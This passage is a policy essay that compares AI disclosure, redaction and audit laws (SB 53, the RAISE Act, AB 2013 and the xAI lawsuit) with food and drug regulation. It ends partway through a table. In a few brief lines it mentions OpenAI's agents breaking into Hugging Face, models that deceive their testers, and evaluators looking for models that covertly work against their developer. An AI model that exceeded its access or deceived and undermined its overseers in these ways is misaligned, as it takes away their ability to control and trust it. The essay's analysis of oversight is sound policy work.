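Later work supports expecting only modest changes in what buyers choose. A 2025 Cochrane review found that calorie labels reduced the energy in people's food choices by about 1.8 per cent, or 11 calories in a 600-calorie meal. Chile achieved larger reductions with blunter labels. Since 2016 it has required black warning signs on food that exceeds set limits for sugar, calories and other nutrients. *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and Otero, 2023) found that sugar and calorie intake fell by 7 to 9 per cent. Many producers changed their recipes,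 and a suspiciously large number of products ended up just below the limits.

The AI disclosures don't give developers a number like this to lower. Under AB 2013, a developer answers yes or no on whether its data include copyrighted or personal material. Any company that trains on much of the web will answer yes, even if it halves its use of unlicensed books. A law could require developers to report the share of their training tokens under licence, which they could raise and newspapers could compare across companies. But customers would still need a competing model that was about as good, and Shen and colleagues doubt one would exist if every strong model depended on the same sort of data.

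A badly chosen disclosure requirement can also make the product worse. When sesame became a major allergen under American law in 2023, some bakeries found it easier to add sesame to their bread and declare it than to keep out every trace. AI developers can do something similar in their disclosures by stating that any dataset may contain anything, and Google's wording comes close to that.

### Ingredients that don't predict behaviour

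Testing a model is a better way to learn how it behaves than reading a list of its training datasets. A person with a peanut allergy can tell from an ingredient list not to eat a biscuit, but an expert can't predict a model's behavior from its datasets with the same confidence. Developers can give some documents more weight than others, and later training can make a model refuse requests that it has the knowledge to answer. Shen and colleagues also point out that representative data are neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model.

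Training data gives some indication of what a model knows. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed documents about dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models did much worse on questions about the subject, and further training on such material was slow to restore the knowledge. But the models could still use the information when someone supplied it in the prompt. These results are a reason to include filtering in provenance reports, but a record of filtering doesn't prove that a model is safe.

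Tracing doesn't depend on predicting which items will cause harm. Once someone finds contaminated lettuce by other means, records show where the rest of the lot went, even though they can't show which leaves carry *E. coli* and most of the lot may be harmless. Similarly, a regulator could find the models that trained on a poisoned forum without a theory of how forum posts shape model behaviour.

Tracing needs different documents from those the new laws produce. A public summary has no lot codes, doesn't list which version of a dataset went into which version of a model, and would take weeks to match with another company's summary. The EU's file for the AI Office is closer to what tracing needs, but it describes one model at a time. Investigators would need codes linked across companies, and rules for how long developers must keep them and how quickly they must hand them over. Developers probably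 already track dataset versions for their own engineering, so the main new work would be agreeing on codes with suppliers and customers.

These records could also stay private. Under the traceability rule, a food company keeps its own records and gives them to the FDA on request. An AI developer could do the same and publish only a short summary.

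## What developers may redact from their reports

Drug companies also want to keep some records private, but they give the regulator the full file, including the recipe, the factory methods and the results for each patient. The regulator then publishes an edited version. AI laws also allow reports to be edited before publication, but mostly without a regulator that sees the full version. Under California's SB 53, the developer writes the report, chooses what to remove and keeps the only complete copy.

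### How drug regulators publish files that contain secrets

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request documents from an American federal agency, but one exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The FDA's regulations define a trade secret fairly narrowly, as a commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device used to make a product. A method of coating tablets qualifies, but the number of patients who had heart attacks doesn't. Confidential commercial information is a broader category that includes, for example, suppliers' names. The Supreme Court widened this category in 2019 by ruling that a company needn't show that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm.

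A 2007 law requires the FDA to post its review file online within 30 days of approving a drug with a new active ingredient. The file contains the assessments by the agency's doctors, statisticians and chemists, with manufacturing secrets blacked out. It must also record serious disagreements with the company and within the review team. The redactions don't remove the trial results, so Turner and colleagues could use FDA reviews to check what journals had published about antidepressants.

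When the FDA turns a drug down, it sends the company a "complete response letter" explaining why. For years it kept most of these letters confidential unless it later approved the drug, so investors and patients had to rely on the company's press release, if there was one. In 2015 Lurie and colleagues at the FDA compared 61 letters with what the companies had announced. The press releases included only 14 per cent of the statements in the letters. Seven letters reported more deaths among patients taking the drug, but only one press release mentioned this.

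In July 2025 the FDA published about 200 redacted letters, although many were already in the files of drugs it had since approved. In September it added 89 letters about drugs it had not approved, and promised to release new letters soon after sending them. It removes trade secrets, confidential commercial information and personal details from the letters before publishing them. If a company issues a favorable press release, anyone can now compare it with the letter.

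The European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes companies' own clinical reports, under a policy it adopted in 2014. The agency presumes that clinical results are not commercially confidential. A company proposes and justifies each commercial redaction, and the agency decides whether to accept it. The company can challenge that decision in court. In the first year of publication, the agency released about 1.3 million pages on some 50 medicines and accepted roughly a quarter of the proposed commercial redactions. The accepted redactions affected about 130 pages, or 0.01 per cent of the total.

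Companies that redact their own documents can be much less forthcoming. In 2018, Marquardsen, Ogden and Gøtzsche examined 17 redacted trial protocols from Denmark. They found the most redactions in the sections on data analysis, missing data and side effects, where earlier research had found published trials least trustworthy. Even the same company redacted different things in different protocols. The sample was small and Gøtzsche is a long-standing critic of the industry, but a plan for handling missing data seems unlikely to reveal a trade secret.

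Oregon offers a larger example of what happens when nobody challenges the companies. Since 2018 it has required drug makers to explain large price rises to the state, which posts the reports online but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. Companies had made 4,865 trade-secret claims in 1,112 reports by May 2020, according to *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (Koh and Bea, 2025). The industry's trade association put the total above 10,500 by the end of 2023. Oregon has never published anything that a company claimed as a trade secret. Many of the claims may be valid, but a company that knows the state won't overrule it has little reason to limit its claims.

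### Who should see what

An AI law could use four levels of access: the public, vetted researchers and auditors, the regulator, and officials with security clearance. The EMA already has two levels of public access to its clinical reports. Anyone who registers can read them on screen, but only people who identify themselves and have a non-commercial purpose can download them. The table shows one way the four levels could apply to AI.

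| Information | Public | Vetted researchers and auditors | Regulator | Classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores | Scores, number of runs and test conditions | Transcripts and private questions | Everything except classified results | Results of secret government tests |
| Data sources | Large datasets by name | Searches for particular works | Full list with batch codes | Rarely anything |
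| Security measures | Whether an auditor found that the developer met a named standard | Design of the controls | Weaknesses not yet fixed | Intelligence about likely attackers |
| Dangerous capabilities | The dangers tested for and how serious the results were | Enough detail to repeat the tests | Detailed findings and safeguards | Working attack methods and weapon designs |

Test scores should nearly always be public. Someone who wants to misuse a released model can find out what it does by trying it, so they learn little from a score. Customers and journalists can't easily repeat the developer's tests, especially those run with safeguards off. Private test questions need more protection than scores because developers could train on them.

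It is harder to decide whether developers should be allowed to redact their data sources. Developers may hide them to keep an advantage over rivals or to avoid copyright lawsuits, and readers of the redacted report cannot tell which. A regulator with the full list could tell whether a developer was hiding an exclusive deal with a publisher or the use of pirated novels.

Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, suggests that a company tell the public whether its security meets its commitments. The company would also tell the government which security measures it uses and where it stands on a five-level scale developed by RAND, an American research organisation. Publishing every company's level would make companies easier to compare, but it would also show thieves which ones are least secure.

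Belfield focuses mostly on what to share before training. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) cover a model's whole life in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* and propose different limits on sharing. They would give details of training and planned uses only to governments, because rivals could exploit this information. Governments, independent experts and other developers would all receive evidence of dangerous abilities, accidents and safeguards. If a developer learned that a rival's model could deceive its testers, for instance, it could check its own model for the same ability. Only companies that reported would receive reports, so that none could take information without contributing any.

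It makes sense for a developer to send competitors a warning about a danger and a test for it, but much less sense to send them a working method for attacking a water supply. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap, since a training technique can make a model both safer and more capable. They also say that a government body receiving the reports should be able to keep secrets, understand the material, act on it and remain independent. The European Medicines Agency meets most of these conditions, but in December 2020 hackers stole documents about the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine from it and put some of them online. It may be safer for officials to read the most sensitive material at the developer's offices than to take a copy.

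### Three sets of redaction rules

California's and New York's laws on frontier developers include redaction rules. In 2025 Anthropic published a proposed framework that could apply at the federal, state or international level. The table uses the version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, 2025 text | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted grounds | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws | Trade secrets, public safety, privacy of employees and customers, information that other laws protect or control | Trade secrets, confidential business information, material risks to public safety or the model's security |
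| Must the developer describe and justify each removal? | Yes, as far as the reason for secrecy allows | No | Yes, briefly |
| How long must it keep the full copy? | Five years | While the model is deployed, plus five years | Five years for safety frameworks; no rule for system cards |
| Who may see the full copy? | Nobody named | The attorney general and the state's homeland security division, on request | Nobody named |

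The final law kept the redaction clause described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of a July 2025 draft. The attorney general could probably demand an unredacted copy of a report during an investigation, but would first need a reason to open one. Developers also have to keep the original safety report for only five years, so if a model stays in use for six, the developer could discard the report while customers still depend on the model.

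New York's original text was the closest to drug regulation because it let state officials ask for the full safety plan, but it didn't require developers to explain the redactions in the public version. The March 2026 amendment replaced much of the act with California's wording, which requires that explanation but doesn't give any official a right to see the full plan.

Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* has the broadest ground for redaction, "confidential business information." This could cover almost anything a company keeps to itself, whereas a trade secret must get some of its value from being secret. Companies must justify each removal, which limits redaction a little, but nobody outside the company could check the justification.

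The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models follows the drug approach more closely. It is voluntary, though most leading developers have signed at least its safety chapter. Signatories to that chapter agree to give the AI Office their full safety frameworks and model reports, but may remove sensitive material from the summaries they publish.

### One paragraph under the rules

Suppose that Alder, the invented developer in the poisoned-forum example, writes this paragraph about a new model:

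> With its safeguards off, Alder-2 completed 212 of 400 virology tasks, while experts completed 148 on average. It did best on Procedure K, where it corrected an error in the published instructions. Most of its knowledge of Procedure K came from manuals that we license from Harrow Press. Our filter blocked 97 per cent of dangerous requests but missed those written in Old Norse. Eleven employees can copy the model's parameters. Our head of biosecurity advised against release.

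All three sets of rules let Alder remove the name of the procedure and the mention of Old Norse, because both would help someone misuse the model. The publisher's name is a plausible trade secret if Alder has kept the deal confidential. Alder can redact the number of employees with access under SB 53's cybersecurity ground or Anthropic's ground for protecting the model. New York's 2025 text has no cybersecurity ground, so Alder would have to argue that a theft of the model would endanger the public.

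Alder would probably most like to remove the last sentence, but it isn't a trade secret and wouldn't help an attacker. SB 53 and New York's 2025 text offer no obvious ground for removing it. Under Anthropic's framework, Alder could call it confidential business information. An honest redaction under SB 53 might read:

> With its safeguards off, Alder-2 completed 212 of 400 virology tasks, while experts averaged 148. It did best on one laboratory procedure (details removed: public safety). Most of its knowledge of the procedure came from licensed manuals (publisher removed: trade secret). Our filter blocked 97 per cent of dangerous requests (description of the requests not blocked removed: public safety). (One sentence on access to the parameters removed: cybersecurity.) Our head of biosecurity advised against release.

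The edited paragraph is still alarming, as it should be, but SB 53 doesn't require Alder to publish it. The July 2025 draft would have required developers to publish the results of their risk assessments and, if a release would pose a catastrophic risk, their reasons for going ahead. The final law requires large developers to publish only summaries of the assessments and results. Alder could write that its model "performed strongly on some virology tasks" and that it had "judged its safeguards sufficient".

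That summary contains no redactions, so Alder has nothing to describe or justify. SB 53 does ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Both of Alder's claims are true, but a court might find the second misleading because it leaves out the biosecurity head's advice. The FDA's reviewers write their own assessment of a drug, so the company can't leave their doubts out of it. A redaction rule for AI would first need to specify which facts a report must contain, and then which of them a developer may remove.

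### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 case about test data on pesticides, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property. For several years, the law had guaranteed that the Environmental Protection Agency would keep companies' trade secrets confidential, and the Court held that publishing data submitted in that period could be a taking. But companies that submitted data after the law gave notice that the agency might publish safety data could not claim a taking if it did, because they had accepted that risk in exchange for permission to sell their products.

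Cigarette makers had more success in 2002, when a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law requiring them to give the state a list of each brand's ingredients, which the state could then publish. The court held that the law took their recipes without compensation. The ruling complicates the comparison some people make between training-data disclosures and ingredient labels.

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, relied on both cases when it challenged AB 2013, California's law on training-data summaries. It sued in December 2025 and posted a short disclosure the next day that it said revealed no secrets. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) asked the court to stop California from enforcing the law against the company while the case continued. It argued that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, are valuable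 because rivals don't know them.

xAI argued that the state would destroy its right to exclude others from these details by forcing it to publish them, and that this would be a taking no matter how good the state's reasons were. It said it had no warning because it began investing in early 2023, before legislators introduced the bill. It also objected that the law applies retroactively.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request on 4 March 2026. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had not shown that its own were. The company conceded that many developers use overlapping data, and it never alleged that its datasets were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency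 Law* (2026) quotes him criticising its "generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI could fix this by giving the court specifics under seal, so the ruling doesn't settle whether a developer that did so would win.

### Disclosure as compelled speech

xAI also argued that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. Under American law, much depends on how strictly a court examines the requirement. Courts are most lenient about rules that make a seller state plain, uncontroversial facts about a product. For other commercial speech, the state has to show that the rule directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. Outside commercial speech, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive.

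California had required large platforms to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (Smith, 2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, sided with Elon Musk's social media company X against this requirement. The court thought it went beyond describing a product and made companies speak on contested political questions.

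Bernal thought AB 2013 was different because buyers can use facts about training data to choose between models. His example was a buyer who wants to know whether a model was trained on certain medical data. He applied the middle test and said it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use such information. But he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this point, because evidence might show that high-level summaries are of little use. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints long extracts from his order.

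xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. The judges seemed sceptical of xAI and cited their court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They had not published a decision by 28 November, as Popular AI (2026) reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

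In the Oregon drug-price case, Koh and Bea agreed that the takings claim against the state's law failed, but Bea thought that making companies explain their pricing was compelled non-commercial speech. In June the Supreme Court asked for the federal government's views on whether to hear the case, as Moreno (2026) reports in *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*. SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day* lists two questions in the petition: how closely courts should examine reporting requirements, and whether companies in highly regulated industries can expect to keep their trade secrets at all.

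Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad First Amendment ruling for xAI could also undermine three safety laws: SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. In some ways these laws are more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than AB 2013. A list of datasets is fairly plain fact, whereas a safety framework contains a company's opinions about which catastrophes are likely and what to do about them. A court could find that such a framework is more like the social media reports than an ingredient label.

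Supporters of AB 2013 compare it to an ingredient label. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, point out that the law requires only general descriptions and that food and drug companies also fought disclosure rules for decades. Rashkovich's organisation and the Knight Institute have each filed a brief against xAI in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

The two constitutional arguments give legislators opposing incentives. Requiring less detail makes a law less likely to expose a real trade secret, but it also makes it harder for the state to show that the disclosure helps anyone. LawAI, a legal research institute, describes provisions that accommodate trade secrets as a safety valve against takings claims, but accepts that they may undercut transparency. SB 53 has a trade-secret clause of this kind, and AB 2013 doesn't.

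Giving the full report to a regulator in confidence would avoid much of the problem, because a trade secret that only the regulator sees keeps most of its value. According to PPC Land, Bernal also distinguished between making a company report to the government and making it address the public directly, which generally calls for strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial. The Supreme Court could still change the rules for government reporting if it takes the Oregon case.

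### Whether redaction empties the report

Critics worry that developers will redact whatever embarrasses them and leave nothing informative in their reports. The Danish protocols and Oregon's thousands of trade-secret claims support this concern. But the EMA examined each proposed redaction and published nearly everything, which suggests that this outcome isn't inevitable. An AI regulator could use the same procedure, though it would have to approve more redactions because, unlike the EMA, it would be dealing with instructions for making weapons.

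A redaction that hides a fixable weakness could expire after, say, 90 days unless the developer showed that it needed more time. A filter's blind spot, for example, is useful to attackers until the developer fixes it, and after that other developers can learn from it. This is why software companies often publish flaws after fixing them. A redaction that hides a dangerous laboratory method shouldn't expire, because the method stays dangerous.

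The risk of helping rivals is a weaker reason for secrecy when the secret is a safety measure. If Birch copies Alder's filter, Alder may lose a selling point, but Birch's users get a safer model. Alder might invest less in its next filter if competitors could always copy it, so there is a case for protecting the code while publishing what the filter does and how often it fails. The recipe for a training dataset deserves more protection, because copying it could help a rival build a more capable model that is no safer.

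Reviewing proposed redactions takes staff time. The EMA suspended most publication of clinical reports in 2018, when Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam, and began to resume only in September 2023. But its first-year releases averaged about 26,000 pages per medicine, while a long system card runs to a few hundred, and there are far fewer frontier models than medicines. A small office could probably read every proposed redaction if its staff could tell dangerous details from embarrassing ones. It would also have to keep disputed passages secret until a court ruled, because publication could not be undone if the developer won.

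## Written safety plans, inspections and audits

A regulator who reads an unredacted report learns what a company claims to do, but still has to check whether the company does it. Food producers write a hazard plan that sets out what could go wrong at each stage of production and how staff will notice, and inspectors can compare the plan with what happens in the factory. California's SB 53 and similar AI laws require developers to write a safety plan, but mostly don't provide for inspections to check whether they follow it.

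### The hazard plan, with milk as the example

In the 1960s the food company Pillsbury had to make meals for NASA that wouldn't make astronauts ill. Testing the finished food was little help, because each test destroyed the portion tested and Pillsbury would have had to test much of a batch to be confident about the rest. Together with NASA and the US Army, it worked out how to control the production process instead. The method became known as hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). American regulators made it compulsory for seafood and meat in the 1990s, and the food safety act of 2011 extended a broader version to most other food factories.

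Pasteurised milk illustrates the seven steps well, although dairies follow a detailed code of their own. The dairy first lists the hazards. Raw milk can carry salmonella and other bacteria, as well as drug residues and cleaning fluid. Next it finds the control point, the step at which it can remove a hazard. For bacteria, that step is heating. The dairy sets a minimum limit of 72 °C (161 °F) for 15 seconds. A thermometer at the end of the heated tube monitors the milk continuously, and if the temperature drops too low, a valve corrects the problem by sending the milk back to be heated again. Staff verify the system by comparing the thermometer with a second one and by testing the milk for an enzyme that proper heating destroys. Finally, the dairy keeps the temperature charts so that an inspector can later check how hot the milk was at any given time.

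The limit comes from measurements of how quickly heat kills bacteria. If D is the number of seconds that a given temperature takes to kill 90 per cent of them, the share still alive after t seconds is:

surviving share = 10^(−t/D)

Suppose heating milk to 72 °C kills 90% of the remaining bacteria every three seconds. After 15 seconds, one bacterium in 100,000 is left. If a faulty heater lets the milk cool until the same reduction takes six seconds, about one in 316 is left after 15 seconds.

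A good limit protects people only from hazards that reach the control point. In 1985, salmonella in pasteurised milk from one Illinois dairy caused more than 16,000 confirmed infections. Investigators suspected that raw milk had leaked into milk that had already been pasteurised.

### An AI risk in the same form

Suppose Alder, the invented developer of Alder-2, writes a hazard plan for the risk that its model helps someone make a biological weapon.

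| Step | Pasteurised milk | Alder's model |
|---|---|---|
| List the hazard | Bacteria in raw milk | A user with little training gets help making a dangerous virus |
| Find the control point | Heating | The decision to release, and the filter on requests and answers |
| Set the limit | 72 °C for 15 seconds | Add safeguards once the model could give a novice significant help |
| Monitor | Continuous thermometer | Tests at fixed points in training; scans of users' conversations |
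| Correct | A valve sends the milk back | Delay the release, tighten the filter or close the account |
| Verify | Second thermometer, enzyme test | Outside experts try to get past the filter |
| Keep records | Temperature charts | Transcripts, test results and the reasons for each decision |

Most of the steps carry over well enough, but the limit doesn't. Real frameworks use wording much like Alder's. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a "High" capability as one that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a "Critical" capability as one that could introduce unprecedented new pathways. A system at the High level must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI deploys it. Two careful people could read the same test results and disagree about whether a model has reached either level, or about what "sufficiently" requires.

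Alder could replace the words with a number, for example by promising to add safeguards to any model that completes 200 of its 400 virology tasks. Alder-2, which completes 212, would exceed that limit. Anyone could then check whether Alder kept its promise. But nobody knows how much more likely an attack becomes when a model's score rises from 188 to 212, because no one has measured the equivalent of D. The score also depends on the tools and budget that the testers allow, so two tests of the same model can give different results, whereas two good thermometers in the same milk agree. Attackers also search a filter for gaps, while bacteria don't search the tube for a cool spot.

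Researchers could narrow the gap with controlled trials in which novices attempt laboratory work on harmless stand-ins for a pathogen, some using the model and some not. Such trials would be the closest equivalent to a heating experiment, but their results would apply to only one model, which the developer might replace before the trial ended.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which compares AI practice with aviation and nuclear power, offers a partial answer. A developer would first state how much risk it accepts, then choose a measurable sign of danger and a measurable target for the safeguards. Alder might promise that any model scoring above 200 gets a filter that stops 99 of 100 expert attacks. The paper also recommends doing this work before the final training run, when it is less of a burden. Measurable signs and targets would make plans much easier to check, although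 experts would still have to estimate how the score relates to the accepted risk.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 developers and finds that they all include thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protection against theft of the model's parameters, and limits on deployment. Each company writes its own thresholds.

### Holding a company to its own plan

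SB 53 copies the central feature of the hazard plan. A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's thresholds for catastrophic risk, its safeguards, its security, its use of outside assessors and how it manages risks from models it uses only in-house. The developer must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change. The state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, so promises that were once voluntary are now enforceable.

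Food law goes further than SB 53 by requiring that a safety plan be adequate. Under the 2011 rules, a producer needs evidence that a control such as a heating step works, and the FDA can find a plan inadequate even if the producer follows it. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its thresholds but sets no minimum for them. Alder could write that it will add biological safeguards once a model completes 390 of 400 virology tasks, release Alder-2 without any, and probably still comply with the law.

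Enforcing companies' written commitments also gives them a reason to keep those commitments vague. A developer may satisfy the statute by promising "appropriate mitigations", whereas a dairy that promised "appropriate heating" would not count as having a plan. An investigator would struggle to show that the developer had broken such a promise.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), distinguishes compliance assurance, which checks whether a developer follows its framework, from adequacy assurance, which checks whether the framework is good enough. SB 53 provides a legal basis only for compliance assurance, and New York has adopted much of the same wording. The EU comes closest to the food safety model because its AI Office can request a developer's documents and run its own evaluations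 of general-purpose AI models.

### How food and drug inspectors work

FDA investigators can enter a food or drug factory at any reasonable time, and in the United States they usually arrive unannounced. They show their credentials, walk the production line, take samples and copy records. Prices, finances and some research data are off limits. If they see problems, they give the manager a written list of them, called a Form 483, before they leave. The company normally has 15 working days to reply if it wants the FDA to consider its answer before deciding on a warning letter. The agency can then come back, seize goods or go to court. Refusing an inspection is an offence, and since 2012 the law has treated drugs from a factory that refuses as adulterated and therefore illegal to sell.

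The weak point of food inspections is their frequency. The 2011 act requires the FDA to inspect high-risk food factories at least once every three years and others at least once every five. In January 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the FDA had not met its inspection targets since 2018.

Meat plants are inspected much more closely. Inspectors from the Department of Agriculture must be present whenever a slaughterhouse operates, and they examine every carcass. At plants that process meat, they visit at least once a shift. A plant can't sell meat without their mark, so an inspector can stop production by leaving. People who propose putting examiners inside AI companies usually mention banks and nuclear plants, but slaughterhouse inspectors are the older example and have more immediate power.

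### Ingredients that companies clear themselves

Food law also lets companies make some safety decisions that inspectors never see. In 1958, Congress decided that ingredients didn't need FDA approval if experts generally recognised them as safe, and it had things like vinegar and pepper in mind. A company can decide for itself that a new ingredient qualifies, and it doesn't have to tell the FDA.

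In 2013 Neltner and colleagues examined 451 decisions that a substance was safe to add to food, all of which companies had voluntarily reported to the FDA between 1997 and 2012. The manufacturer's employees made 22 per cent of the decisions, employees of a consulting firm it had chosen made 13 per cent, and panels picked by the manufacturer or its consultant made the rest.

In 2022 nearly 400 people reported falling ill after eating a lentil dish from Daily Harvest, an American meal company, and 133 went to hospital. The suspected cause was tara flour, a protein-rich ingredient made from the seeds of a Peruvian tree. Two years later the FDA concluded that the flour did not meet the standard for exemption from approval before sale. A check before sale should settle that question before anyone eats the product.

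A frontier developer similarly decides whether its own model has crossed its own threshold. Alder writes the threshold, runs the tests and interprets the result. Under SB 53 it must at least publish a summary of its assessment, which is more than the maker of a self-certified ingredient has to do.

### The peanut factory's superior rating

Many large food companies require their suppliers to pass private audits rather than relying on FDA visits. Kellogg bought peanut paste from the Peanut Corporation of America on this basis. The peanut company chose the auditing firm, AIB International, paid it, and knew when the auditor was coming. In 2008 AIB rated the company's plant in Georgia "superior". The *New York Times* later reported that the auditor was an expert in fresh produce who didn't know that peanuts could carry salmonella.

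After the outbreak, FDA inspectors found mould, cockroaches and a leaking roof at the plant. They had to use emergency powers to get the company's laboratory records, which showed 12 positive tests for salmonella in 2007 and 2008. Nestlé had sent its own staff to audit the plant in 2002 and refused to buy from it. Those auditors also worked for a company with money at stake, but Nestlé would have had to sell the peanuts itself.

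Even an independent auditor might have missed the salmonella without a right to see the laboratory records. Georgia's state inspectors, whom the peanut company did not pay, had also visited the plant repeatedly, partly under contract to the FDA, and had reported mostly minor faults. Neither they nor the private auditor had seen the positive tests. The case therefore supports the lesson people usually draw from it, that a firm shouldn't pay its own auditor, less clearly than they suggest.

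Better evidence about payment comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired private auditors to measure their pollution. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues published a randomised experiment on this system. Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles, when the true figure was 59 per cent. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the readings. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, and the plants then polluted less. The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment can't show how much the central fund would have achieved without the repeat readings. It is also easier to repeat a pollution reading than a test of whether a model would help a terrorist.

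### Who would check AI developers

Illinois will require annual independent audits of compliance from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a summary of the state rules. This goes further than the laws of California and New York, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups with Illinois's. Such audits can show that a developer follows its framework, but not necessarily that the framework is adequate.

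California is setting up a system of AI auditors but does not yet require anyone to use them. Governor Newsom signed two bills in September 2026. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity. On 18 November a panel convened by Newsom recommended compulsory independent testing during training, development and deployment. It also recommended that the state license auditors, revoke the licences of those that lack independence or skill, and consider assigning auditors to developers. Legislators could turn these recommendations into bills from 7 December.

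Rif Saurous, a member of staff at METR, told California's senate in October that auditors were under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that the laboratories would keep working with them (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026).

Some developers already give outsiders access. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to embed evaluators in their companies. That summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research will look for models that covertly work against their developer, METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in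 OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Depending on the project, the assessors may see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

This is more than outsiders have usually had, but Sam Altman had promised employee-level access. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. She objected that the assessors had narrow assignments, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects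 to deepen the arrangement.

Internal messages matter because the most damaging evidence against a company is often something an employee wrote to a colleague. The peanut company's laboratory results were evidence of this kind. An assessor who sees only the material a project requires can judge that project well but miss a warning sent to the head of research.

OpenAI linked its programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed with President Trump in September. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord's main measures as safety assessments by internal and external auditors, and notes that Trump has encouraged "self-policing". The accord is voluntary, so a company can ignore its auditor's findings without breaking any law.

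The FRONTIER Act would write independent verifiers into federal law. Anthropic's draft bill does something similar, according to Baker Botts. Evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review each developer and would have to report an imminent catastrophic danger to the department within 72 hours, which gives them a duty to someone other than their client. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis prefers a standards body funded by the developers.

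### Government examiners first

ARI doesn't think a healthy market of private verifiers exists yet, so its blueprint starts with government examiners. The blueprint would cover developers that train models with at least 10^26 FLOP and spend at least $100 million a year on training. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for these developers' frameworks in five areas of risk, including biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. Some examiners would test the models, while a standing team modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of big banks would examine how each company works.

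Testing models and inspecting developers are both necessary. A developer may fail to respond when a test shows that a model has crossed a threshold, and an on-site examiner can discover that the developer never ran the test.

Private verifiers would join later, one area of risk at a time, and only after an official certified that enough competent ones existed. At first, each developer would choose one verifier for an area, and the government would examine the same area itself. In the final phase, the government would assign a second verifier alongside the one the developer chose. Any marked difference between the two sets of findings would trigger a review, which would make a lenient verifier easier to spot. The government would always do some examinations itself so that its staff kept their skills, and it alone would judge whether a framework is adequate.

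*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short anonymous proposal that circulated in November, also relies on federal employees. Government laboratories and security agencies would publish a common scale of AI hazards within six months, with safeguards to match each level. The scale would be modeled on the hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Federal examiners would then work inside the leading companies with full access to facilities and models.

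The hazard scale is a sensible attempt to supply the missing limit, but it would be harder to apply than biosafety levels are. A biosafety level mostly follows from the organism, so everyone who works with Ebola virus knows it belongs at the highest level. Someone would have to test each new AI model to place it on the scale, and such testing is difficult.

| Scheme | Who checks | Access | Who chooses and pays | Power to act |
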